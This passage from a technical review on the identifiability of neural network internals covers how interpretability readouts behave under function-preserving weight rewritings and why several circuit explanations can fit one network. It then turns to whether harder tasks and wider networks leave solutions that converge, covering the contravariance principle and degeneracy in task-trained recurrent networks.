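Zambon, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches*, use the noise from minibatches as part of the sampling noise. They measure how much each weight's gradient fluctuates across minibatches, then add only enough artificial noise to reach the intended temperature. They also assign a larger mass to weights with noisier gradients, so that the batches contribute only a small part of the total noise.

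The tests used networks with 11,160, 101,610 and 1,006,110 parameters on an artificial task with ten classes and five training examples per parameter. In the smallest network, the new method's average loss, weight size and training error agreed with those from hybrid Monte Carlo to within about 2%. Hybrid Monte Carlo explored the two smaller networks faster, but in the largest it barely moved from its starting point in the time the new method took to spread across the distribution. Accuracy was checked only in the smallest network, so the evidence at a million parameters mainly shows that the new method moves well, which does not prove that it samples the right distribution.

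The choice of temperature also affected how well the networks generalized. At a temperature of 10⁻⁷, the largest network misclassified 1.4% of the training examples but 17% of new ones. The average loss jumped at about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and just above that temperature the error on new examples fell to 11.3%, close to the roughly 10% that noise in the data makes unavoidable. An ensemble with a very strict tolerance on the training loss can therefore consist of overfitted networks whose internals may partly reflect noise in the training set.

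These experiments tracked the loss, the size of the weights and the error rate, but not hidden activity, so they don't show which internal readouts vary at that scale. A million parameters is also small by current standards. Researchers have run samplers on language models with a billion or more weights, but these explore only the area around one trained solution, and even that proved difficult in Pythia-1B. Most of the evidence about the internals of large networks still comes from retraining and steered searches, neither of which samples the solution set according to a known measure.

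## Which measurements stay the same when the weights are rewritten?

Sampling a large network's solution set is slow and usually incomplete, but parameter symmetries provide alternative optima with almost no computation. If a measurement differs between a network and its reordered or rescaled copy, the function the network computes does not determine that measurement.

### The invariance test

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made this a requirement for attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Two networks with the same output on every input should receive the same scores, however they are built. The same test works for any readout:

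1. Apply a change to the weights that provably preserves the function.
2. Run both networks on the same inputs and check that their outputs agree up to rounding error.
3. Compute the readout for both, with the same data and the same random numbers.

The second step is necessary because computers store weights with limited precision. Cha, Kim and colleagues found in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026) that low-precision arithmetic could noticeably change a network's outputs after a mathematically exact rewriting.

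Exactly equivalent networks have the same loss, so a readout that differs between them is not identifiable from the loss. A readout that is the same for all equivalent networks may still vary among equally good networks, as the product aw does in the two-weight network at any positive tolerance. It may also be useless, since a readout that always returns 7 is the same for every network.

### Nine readouts

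Four familiar ways of rewriting the weights are enough to sort the common measurements by whether they stay the same: reordering hidden units, rescaling a ReLU unit by a positive factor c, replacing a unit with two copies that together contribute the same amount, and mixing. Mixing multiplies the hidden activity by an invertible matrix M, and the next weights undo the multiplication. This can be done between the value and output matrices of an attention head, for example.

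Except in the row on labels, the table follows each unit to its new position after reordering.

| readout | changes under | reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a single weight | rescale, mix, split | rescaling multiplies it by any positive number |
| a unit's label ("unit 17 detects edges") | reorder, mix | another unit can take position 17 |
| norm (overall size) of a layer's weights | rescale, mix, split | multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the norm by c |
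| product of weights along a path | mix, split | rescaling cancels, since (a/c)(cw) = aw, but splitting divides the product between two paths |
| derivative of the output with respect to an input | none | it depends only on the function |
| information a linear decoder can extract from a layer | none of the four | if the activity h becomes Mh, decoder weights v can become M^(−T)v and give the same prediction |
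| the decoder's score under regularisation | rescale, mix, split | weaker activity needs larger decoder weights, which the penalty discourages |
| output effect of silencing one unit | mix, split | rescaling cancels, but a copy carries only part of the original effect |
| output effect of silencing a whole layer | none of the four | the next layer receives zeros in every version |

A linear decoder predicts some fact about the input from a weighted sum of hidden activities. Regularisation penalises large decoder weights, which can make the decoder's score depend heavily on the scale of the activities. Suppose a ReLU unit's activity has variance 1 and exactly matches the quantity to be decoded. If the decoder minimises the mean squared error plus its squared weight, it explains 75% of the variance. Rescaling the unit to make its activity ten times stronger raises this to 99.99%, and making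 it ten times weaker lowers it to 2%. Setting every unit's variance to 1 before fitting the decoder removes this effect, but the score can still change under mixing.

Only the derivative of the output with respect to the input stays the same under every rewriting. The two ReLU networks that compute the same tent-shaped function show how some of the other measurements can change. The products of weights along their three paths are 1, −2 and 1 in the original and −1, 2 and −1 in the mirrored version. At x = 2, silencing the first unit changes the output by 3 in the original and not at all in the mirror. A decoder can distinguish x = 2 from x = 3 in the original but not in the mirror, where all the units are inactive for both inputs.

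The effect of setting a whole layer of sigmoid units to zero can change when the weights are rewritten. Flipping a unit's sign adds a constant to the biases of the next layer, and that constant remains when the layer is set to zero. Setting each unit to its average activity instead gives the same result before and after the flip.

If two networks agree only on the data, even their derivatives can differ, for example with respect to a pixel that is black in every image.

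### Attribution, pruning and weight readers

Gradients pass the 2017 test, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not. LRP starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn. One version gives shares only to units that push the output up. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added two units to VGG19, an image classifier. Both units collected signals from parts of the image that had no influence on the output, and their effects on the output cancelled. LRP gave a share to the unit that pushed the output up and none to the other, so nearly all the attribution moved to the irrelevant parts of the image.

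Pruning methods, which remove units to make a network smaller, can fail in the same way. One method removes the units whose activity varies least and replaces each with its average activity. Rescaling a unit changes this variance without changing how much the unit affects the output. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, rescaled units by factors from 0.01 to 100 and compared the units the method kept in functionally identical networks. The overlap was 0.35, about what random selection would give. Multiplying the variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights fixed this. A unit with variance 4 and outgoing weight 1 scores 4, and so does its rescaled version with variance 0.04 and outgoing weight 10.

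The choice of units did not always matter for performance, though. When Asiaee pruned a vision transformer and then retrained it briefly, every method, including random selection, came within 0.7 percentage points of the original accuracy. Pruning with an unreliable score can still produce an adequate network, but researchers cannot use that score to identify which units the function needs.

Cha and colleagues tested classifiers that take another network's weights as their input. Each of those networks stored a picture of one of six shapes by mapping positions to brightness, and the task was to identify the shape. One classifier was 96.7% accurate on the original weights but only 24.2% accurate after the weights were randomly reordered and rescaled; guessing would give about 17%. When the scale of each unit was standardised, it reached 97.5% on both versions. A classifier that used the networks'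 outputs was 100% accurate on both.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual predictions. In a test with 10,000 photographs, rewriting the weights of one published classifier changed 7.3% of its predictions but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because the new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled. It is therefore better to compare predictions case by case.

### Counting components in language models

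In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied the test to a measurement with a built-in significance check. In the models tested, each layer reads and updates a vector for every token (a word or word fragment). Rotating all these vectors leaves the model's output unchanged if the neighbouring weights undo the rotation. In most of the models, any rotation works once certain scaling factors have been absorbed into those weights. One model also subtracts each vector's mean, which limits the choice of rotations.

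*Parallel analysis* counts the directions in which the hidden activity varies more than expected by chance. It computes the variance along each principal direction, then shuffles each coordinate separately across the tokens to destroy the correlations and computes the variances again. It counts the leading directions whose original variance exceeds nearly all the variances from the shuffled data.

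The result of shuffling depends on the coordinates. Suppose two-dimensional activity varies along a single direction with variance 4. If that direction lies along the first coordinate, there are no correlations to destroy, so the shuffled data also have variance 4 and the count is zero. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has variance 2 and the two are perfectly correlated. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so the largest shuffled variance drops to a little over 2 and the count is one.

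Karasan tested five language models with up to 1.7 billion weights on three collections of questions, using five rotations per model. The component count was part of a score used to decide whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer. In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of texts and the decision for 26%. Repeating the shuffles with new random numbers but no rotation changed 74 of 1,200 counts and no decisions.

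The scoring procedure also standardised each coordinate, which could have caused some of the changes. Without this step, the observed variances were the same before and after rotation, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts still changed, so the shuffled comparison must have caused those changes.

More shuffles would not help, because they only estimate a coordinate-dependent comparison more precisely. Karasan also proved that no replacement built from the hidden activity alone can do all of the following:

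- keep the exact distribution of values in every coordinate
- rotate along with the data
- remove the correlations between coordinates

Since a rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate, the first two requirements fix the distribution along every direction. This determines the full distribution of the points, including its correlations. The proof works only if all rotations are allowed, so it does not cover the model with the restricted set of rotations.

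The proposed repair uses inner products between token vectors, which rotation preserves. One score keeps the leading directions that account for 90% of the variance, and another includes all directions but counts the weak ones less. Both changed by less than 10⁻⁷ under rotation. They also separated texts with and without the evidence about as well as the original score did, with medians of 0.697 and 0.712 compared with its 0.703, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The repair covers only rotations, so these scores could still change in parts of a network where rewriting the weights can stretch the activity.

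### Grading a network from its weights alone

Some metrics are meant to judge how well a network is trained without running it on any data. The best known is α, the exponent of a power law fitted to the squared singular values of a layer's weight matrix. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs in different directions, and α describes their spread. Proponents hold that most layers of a well-trained network have an α between 2 and 6, and researchers have used α to guide pruning and set learning rates.

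*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tests α along with matrix norms, measures of rank, an entropy and several related scores. Exact rescaling of a whole layer changes the norms but not α, because multiplying all the singular values by one factor leaves the exponent α the same.

To test α, they therefore replaced whole layers, either resetting a layer to its values before training or drawing new random values for it. Replacing some layers does surprisingly little harm. The table gives results for new random values, with one layer replaced at a time and the results averaged over layers of the same type. For the language models, accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

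| network and type of layer replaced | accuracy before | accuracy after | average α in original network | α of replaced layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large, attention queries, keys and values | 43.9% | 43.6% | 4.0 | 22.9 |
| vision transformer, same type | 79.1% | 77.8% | 4.3 | 18.0 |
| Pythia-1B, same type | 47.7% | 41.6% | 4.8 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-34, second convolution in each block | 73.3% | 36.4% | 3.4 | 23.9 |

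In the first two rows, α left its recommended range while accuracy barely fell. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to about chance, yet in some of these networks the replaced layer had an α near 5, within the recommended range.

Replacing a layer preserves the function only approximately. In the digit networks, resetting one of the third to fifth layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points and left about 96% to 97% of predictions the same. In Pythia-1B and ResNet-34, the function clearly changed. So a change in α after replacement does not strictly prove that α depends on more than the function.

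Giving each ReLU unit its own scaling factor allows an exact test. If a layer's weight matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, its squared singular values are both 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the squared singular values to 100 and 1, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 preserves the function. The spread of the singular values can therefore change while the function stays the same, so neither α nor a measure of rank based on that spread is, in general, a property of the function.

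Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks to recognize digits with α held fixed. Networks with α held between 18 and 20 reached 90.2% accuracy, about the same as those held in the recommended range of 2 to 6. Ordinary training reached 96.8%. α evidently doesn't need to be in the recommended range for good performance on this task. The researchers attribute the fact that trained networks often fall in that range partly to the way starting weights are usually chosen.

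### When a readout should depend on the implementation

A measurement that changes when the weights are rewritten can't be a property of the function alone, but it can still describe how a particular network responds to damage or editing. In the two-weight network, suppose independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 affect both weights. The average loss rises from zero to about 0.02 if a = w = √2, but to about 0.08 if a = 4 and w = 0.5. The increase depends on a² + w², which is also the sharpness of the loss. Rescaling changes this sum, so a measure of robustness to such errors should change too.

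*Not all solutions are created equal* found a related effect in two-layer linear networks. Requiring robustness to input noise left the hidden representation largely unconstrained, but requiring robustness to weight noise made it reflect the task.

The test should therefore use only rewritings that preserve the property being measured. For example, rotating the hidden layer of a linear network doesn't change the network's robustness to independent weight errors of equal size, but rescaling does. A measure of that robustness should therefore stay the same under rotation but need not stay the same under rescaling. Cha and colleagues make the same allowance for sensitivity to the parameters.

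Editing also depends on the implementation. Changing 2x into 3x by adjusting only w means raising w from 0.5 to 0.75 if a = 4, but from 2 to 3 if a = 1. An editor therefore needs to know the network's actual weights, even though the task does not determine them.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that such differences could matter for learning and creativity. They compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. One evolved in Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent. The hidden units of the evolved network divided the picture into more coherent parts. Changing single weights varied the picture's underlying concepts much better in networks organised this way. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poor internal organisation also limits how well large models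 generalise and keep learning, but their direct comparison covers only small networks that each draw one image.

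## Does a network's behaviour determine one circuit explanation?

Many networks can satisfy the same objective. Even when researchers study a single network with fixed weights and measure everything inside it, they can find several incompatible explanations of how it works that all pass the standard tests.

### Circuits, faithfulness and causal alignment

Researchers looking for a *circuit* treat the network as a graph. Its nodes are single units or, in a language model, attention heads and MLP blocks, and its edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a part of this graph that links inputs to outputs. Researchers test it by *ablating* everything outside it, which means replacing the activity there with zero, an average, or values from a different input. The circuit is *faithful* if the network's behaviour hardly changes.

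A faithful circuit shows where a computation takes place, but not what the computation is. To identify the computation, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to hidden units, and test the match with *interchange interventions*. They run the algorithm on one input but set one variable to the value it takes on a second input, then do the same to the matching units in the network. The algorithm and the network are *causally aligned* if their outputs agree for every such swap.

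*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple network with more than one faithful circuit. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is A OR B. If we set either A or B to zero, the output is still X. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are therefore all perfectly faithful, and preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Interventions on single nodes rule out both. When X is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} remains.

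### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output. It had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They searched in both directions, from circuits to interpretations and from algorithms to places in the network that might carry them out:

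| what they searched for | test | number that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| circuits | same answers as the whole network | 85 |
| interpretations of one circuit | every unit acts as a logic gate, consistently with the units that feed it | 536 on average |
| algorithms | perfect causal alignment | both of the two they tried |
| places for those algorithms | perfect causal alignment | 159 in total |

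The first two rows total 45,543 explanations. This total exaggerates the number of distinct ideas about how the network computes XOR, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. The conflict between the two algorithms is more serious, because both matched the network perfectly.

A smaller XOR network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Let s be the sum of the two inputs and let the output be 3·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − ½):

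| s | first unit | second unit | output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

To interpret a unit as a logic gate, we have to divide its three levels into "off" and "on". If we count the first unit as on from 1 upwards and the second as on only at 1.5, the first is an OR gate, the second is an AND gate, and the output is "first and not second". If we instead count the first as on only at 2 and the second as on from 0.5 upwards, the first is an AND gate, the second is an OR gate, and the output is "second and not first". Both interpretations fit all the activity in the table.

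An interchange intervention can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose the network runs on the input (1, 0), but its first unit is set to 2, the value it has on (1, 1). The output becomes 6 − 2 = 4, which counts as 1 if all outputs above ½ do. The first interpretation predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so the second fails. Interchange interventions don't always leave only one interpretation, though. If a later layer copied the OR unit and the output depended only on the copy, the OR variable could be assigned equally well to either layer.

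The usual criteria thus do not settle which of several redundant paths to keep, where to divide a unit's activity, or where to place a variable. Larger networks offer more of these choices. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

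Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain at least one.

### Nearly separate circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for *indirect object identification* (IOI) in GPT-2, an early language model. In this task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

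Both circuits ranked the right name higher every time, even with all other edges set to zero. They had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each less than 4% of the total, and shared 96. Their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the circuits, was 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 91%.

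These circuits are less independent than the overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit from the full network reduced accuracy to 46%, about chance, although 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. The few shared edges may therefore matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues narrowed 11 edges common to 20 circuits to three that achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of the three from the full network reduced accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

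Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that separate groups of neurons could each change a language model's answer. He gave three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights questions that require two steps, such as naming the enemy of the hero of *The Lion King* (first Simba, then Scar). He then replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the first step alone, which usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba. When he tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, he found two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions in the three models, counting only questions on which the full group worked. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between high and low confidence after seeing some of the results.

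### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after A B C D … A B C. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

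| model | overlap within a band | overlap between bands | benefit to other conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

The last column shows edges that the searches selected in only one condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain was nearly as large in the other conditions as in the one the edges came from, so edges that seemed to specialise in rare or common words helped with both.

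Two further tests support the conclusion that there is one mechanism. In the four models above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. In the same models, interchange interventions between frequency bands transferred the expected answer at least 94% of the time.

The researchers then checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised table. The first token indicated which rule to use. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits for the same rule, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

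However, whole circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found with more common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, edges specific to one band again helped with the others, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

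### One task, several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat one circuit as one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than having no circuit.

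In Llama, a circuit found for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on *entity binding*, in which the model must recall, for example, which object is in box D. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. This circuit combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its high faithfulness alone.

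The same could happen within one task. Rai and colleagues therefore made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of items, and tested whether circuits transferred between variants:

| result | pairs of variants | median overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Four of the seven pairs in the last row came from IOI and three from entity binding. None came from adding numbers or completing repeated sequences.

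Overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits share a mechanism. Pairs that transferred in both directions overlapped no more than pairs that transferred in only one. The pairs that failed overlapped more than the largely interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B, although the studies used different search methods and circuit sizes.

Failure to transfer is better evidence of different mechanisms, but it isn't conclusive. If a variant has many faithful circuits, the search may have returned one that fails on the other variant and missed one that works on both. Rai and colleagues allowed for noise by resampling test examples, which does not account for this possibility.

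They also tried to find mechanisms without labels, by grouping examples according to which edges mattered most. This separated the variants in all seven failing pairs, and in four pairs the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently better than with random grouping.

### Can stricter criteria settle the matter?

The most common way to choose between circuits is to prefer the smallest, but this cannot decide between A and B in the OR network because they are the same size. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node.

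Requiring a closer match to the network's output does more to make the circuits alike. Chen and colleagues ran one search method on IOI with two criteria. When a circuit only had to give the right answer, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06. When it had to reproduce the probabilities of all possible next words, the lowest overlap was 0.34. These circuits were also larger, with about 500 edges rather than 320. The stricter criterion still allowed more than one circuit.

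Using several kinds of intervention can reveal faults in an explanation that a single test would miss. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Replacing their activity with values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The preference depended on those neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Méloux and colleagues note that interventions can also mislead, because they may activate pathways that are dormant in normal use.

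A coarser description can merge explanations that differ only in detail, as in the dispute over whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm. Pythia's copying circuits suit such a description because, in the 1.4B model, all 25 attention heads with the typical copying pattern belonged to the core common to every condition. But describing a circuit more coarsely is different from testing it more leniently. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the core's own edges in this model, its accuracy was 0.12. When they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, accuracy rose to about 0.97, so the higher score depended on connections outside the core.

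One can also accept several explanations if they predict equally well. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Whether equal predictions are enough depends on the purpose. The circuits {A} and {B} both predict the OR network's output, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs to know about both nodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes finding a circuit that produces a behaviour from finding *the* circuit that causes it.

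### Which findings hold across training seeds?

Méloux and colleagues trained their small networks from many random seeds. In fewer than 2% of the networks, an algorithm could be located in exactly one place, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The existence of multiple explanations is therefore not specific to one training run, at least in networks of this size.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' two-rule test also held across seeds. Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules, and in six of those seven, a separate ablation test confirmed that the rules depended on different components. The circuit analysis detected the difference in all six.

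The evidence from language models is weaker on this point. The 20 searches in GPT-2 and the three per condition in Pythia varied the search or its data, but not the model's weights. The five Pythia models were trained separately, but they also differed in size. Tigges and co-workers, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, followed IOI circuits through training and across Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They found that the algorithm remained stable while the components that carried it out changed. This suggests that a description of the algorithm is more likely than a list of heads or edges to still hold after retraining, but testing that would require models of the same design trained from different seeds.

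## Do harder tasks and larger networks leave fewer solutions?

Many of the alternative solutions described so far came from simple tasks, such as remembering three bits or adding two numbers. In 2024 Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that, for a network of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions and those solutions are more alike. They called this the *contravariance principle* and meant it to explain why networks trained to recognise objects also predict activity in the visual cortex. In *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Yamins and Nayebi turned a version of the principle into theorems.

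The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that representations converge as networks grow, is broader than contravariance, which concerns two solutions to the same task. Huh and colleagues also compare networks trained on different tasks, such as a vision model and a language model.

Part of the principle is true by definition. If a harder task includes an easier one, every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one, so the set of solutions cannot grow. But a smaller set can be more spread out. Suppose a weight can take any value from 1 to 2 in solutions to the easier task, but only 1 or 2 in solutions to the harder one. If all allowed values are equally likely in each case, the average difference in this weight between two solutions rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

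### From linear agreement to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi compare the values that hidden units in two networks pass to their activation functions. Two layers are *weakly aligned* if an invertible linear map, plus a constant, turns one layer's values into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if the units match one to one. For ReLU networks, matched units may differ by a scaling factor, which can be negative.

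Weak alignment usually allows one network's units to be mixtures of the other's. Suppose two units in network A receive z₁ and z₂, and two in network B receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. The layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in one matches a unit in the other. After the ReLU, A's activity bends where z₁ or z₂ is zero, while B's bends where z₁ = −z₂ or z₁ = z₂. Neither the next layer's weighted sums nor a linear map between the networks can move these bends. So if the next layers are also weakly aligned, the bends must be in the same places, and the units must match.

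The argument requires bends that matter. Yamins and Nayebi call a ReLU unit *used* if the task's inputs take it across zero and its outgoing weights are not all zero. Their measure of a task's difficulty, m(ε), is the smallest number of used units in a given layer with which any network of the given design can reach a loss of at most ε. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers and network A has a loss of at most ε, then

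share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m(ε) / d

where d is the number of units in A's layer. If the task needs 60 used units and the layer has 100, at least 60% have a match. If the layer has 600, the guarantee drops to 10%.

A match also doesn't guarantee that the units of two networks respond to the same inputs. The two mirrored networks for the tent-shaped function are perfectly aligned by this definition, with a scaling factor of −1, but their units respond to opposite inputs.

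### Working backwards from the last layer

The first theorem assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. A second set of theorems explains where this alignment might come from. If two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, under certain conditions they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer these theorems cover. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*.

The proof goes backwards one layer at a time. Once the two networks agree at some layer, each of them expresses the same functions as a weighted sum of the activities one layer earlier:

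b + Σ vⱼ σ(gⱼ) = b′ + Σ v′ᵢ σ(g′ᵢ)

Here gⱼ and g′ᵢ are the inputs to the earlier units, as functions of the original data. If the units in each sum are sufficiently distinct, the two sums can be equal only if their terms match. That gives agreement one layer earlier, and the step repeats. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions occupy zero volume in weight space. They worked out key steps with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro and checked the final proofs themselves.

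Thobani and co-workers found a related pattern in similar image classifiers trained from different seeds. The networks were close to linearly aligned before each non-linear step, much less aligned after it, and close to aligned again before the next.

Since real networks never agree exactly, there is also an approximate version. With a mismatch of e at the last layer, the share of units that match with accuracy θ or better is at least

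1 − e² · (product of the L² for the layers in between) / ((1 − θ)² · d)

where L limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step backwards. Nobody has yet calculated L for a standard network. To see how it matters, suppose that L = 2 for every layer, d = 100 and θ = 0.9. Five layers back, the guaranteed share is 1 − 1,024e². A mismatch of 0.01 guarantees about 90%, but a mismatch of 0.05 guarantees nothing.

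### How minimal are real networks?

Zippering applies only to *minimal* networks, in which no unit's contribution can be reproduced by combining the others. The argument fails when units are redundant. For example, if network A contains a cancelling group of units, network B doesn't need a matching group. The networks that Şimşek and colleagues trained had six spare units each, so they were far from minimal.

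Yamins and Nayebi leave testing whether real networks are minimal to future work, but they argue that large ones may be nearly minimal. The number to compare with m(ε) is the width of a layer, which is far smaller than the number of weights. Vision transformers, for instance, perform a very broad task with layers of 768 or 3,072 units. Language models also keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the added units.

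In the flip-flop task, 11 of a network's 64 units were enough to perform the task at a slightly higher loss after a steered walk. At that loss m(ε) is at most 11, so the first theorem, if it carried over to recurrent tanh networks, would guarantee a match for no more than 17% of the units. This three-bit task is easy, and the share of units needed could be much higher for a hard one. Pruning a layer, or retraining with fewer units, until the loss rises would give an estimate of that share.

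### What 3,400 recurrent networks had in common

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the principle by training 3,400 networks, using 50 random seeds in each of 68 settings. Fifteen settings varied the difficulty of the task, 15 the strength of feature learning (explained below), 12 the number of units and 26 a penalty on the weights. The four tasks were the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, sine wave generation and path integration. In sine wave generation, the network produces a wave at a requested frequency. In path integration, it tracks a position from speed and direction.

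Training stopped soon after the loss reached a threshold fixed for each task. Within a setting, the standard deviation of the final losses was at most 18% of their mean, so the 50 networks were about equally good. Huang and colleagues then measured how much they differed in three respects:

- *Behaviour*: the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial, or in delayed discrimination the delay, was twice as long as in training.
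- *Dynamics*: for each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next pattern of activity from recent ones. They compared the rules of every pair of networks after rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible.
- *Weights*: the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to make it as small as possible.

The main way to make a task harder was to add channels. A flip-flop network with three channels has 8 combinations to remember, and one with 32 has about 4.3 billion. For delayed discrimination, Huang and colleagues also tried a longer delay, and a second output that had to report the size of the difference between the pulses. All these changes had the same effects, shown in the first row:

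| what increased | variation in dynamics | variation in weights | variation in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| difficulty of the task | fell | rose | fell |
| feature learning | fell | rose | rose |
| number of units | fell | fell | fell |
| penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | fell | fell | fell |

*Feature learning* is the degree to which training reshapes a network's hidden activity rather than relying on its initial random features. Harder tasks increased feature learning, so the first two rows are connected. When Huang and colleagues increased feature learning directly, the networks' dynamics on the trained task became more similar, but their behaviour on longer trials became less similar. Average errors on those trials also generally rose, and the researchers suspect overfitting.

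The effects on dynamics and weights also appeared in networks trained to predict a chaotic system. Difficulty had the same effects in gated recurrent units, which Huang and colleagues tested on one task. The first of two more important exceptions concerns width. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rate to keep feature learning constant. Without this correction, the widest flip-flop networks varied more in their dynamics.

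The other exception is hidden activity itself. When the study compared activity patterns without regard to their order in time, none of the four factors consistently reduced the variation. The study therefore supports convergence in dynamics but gives little support to Huh and colleagues' claim about representations.

### Why the weights moved apart

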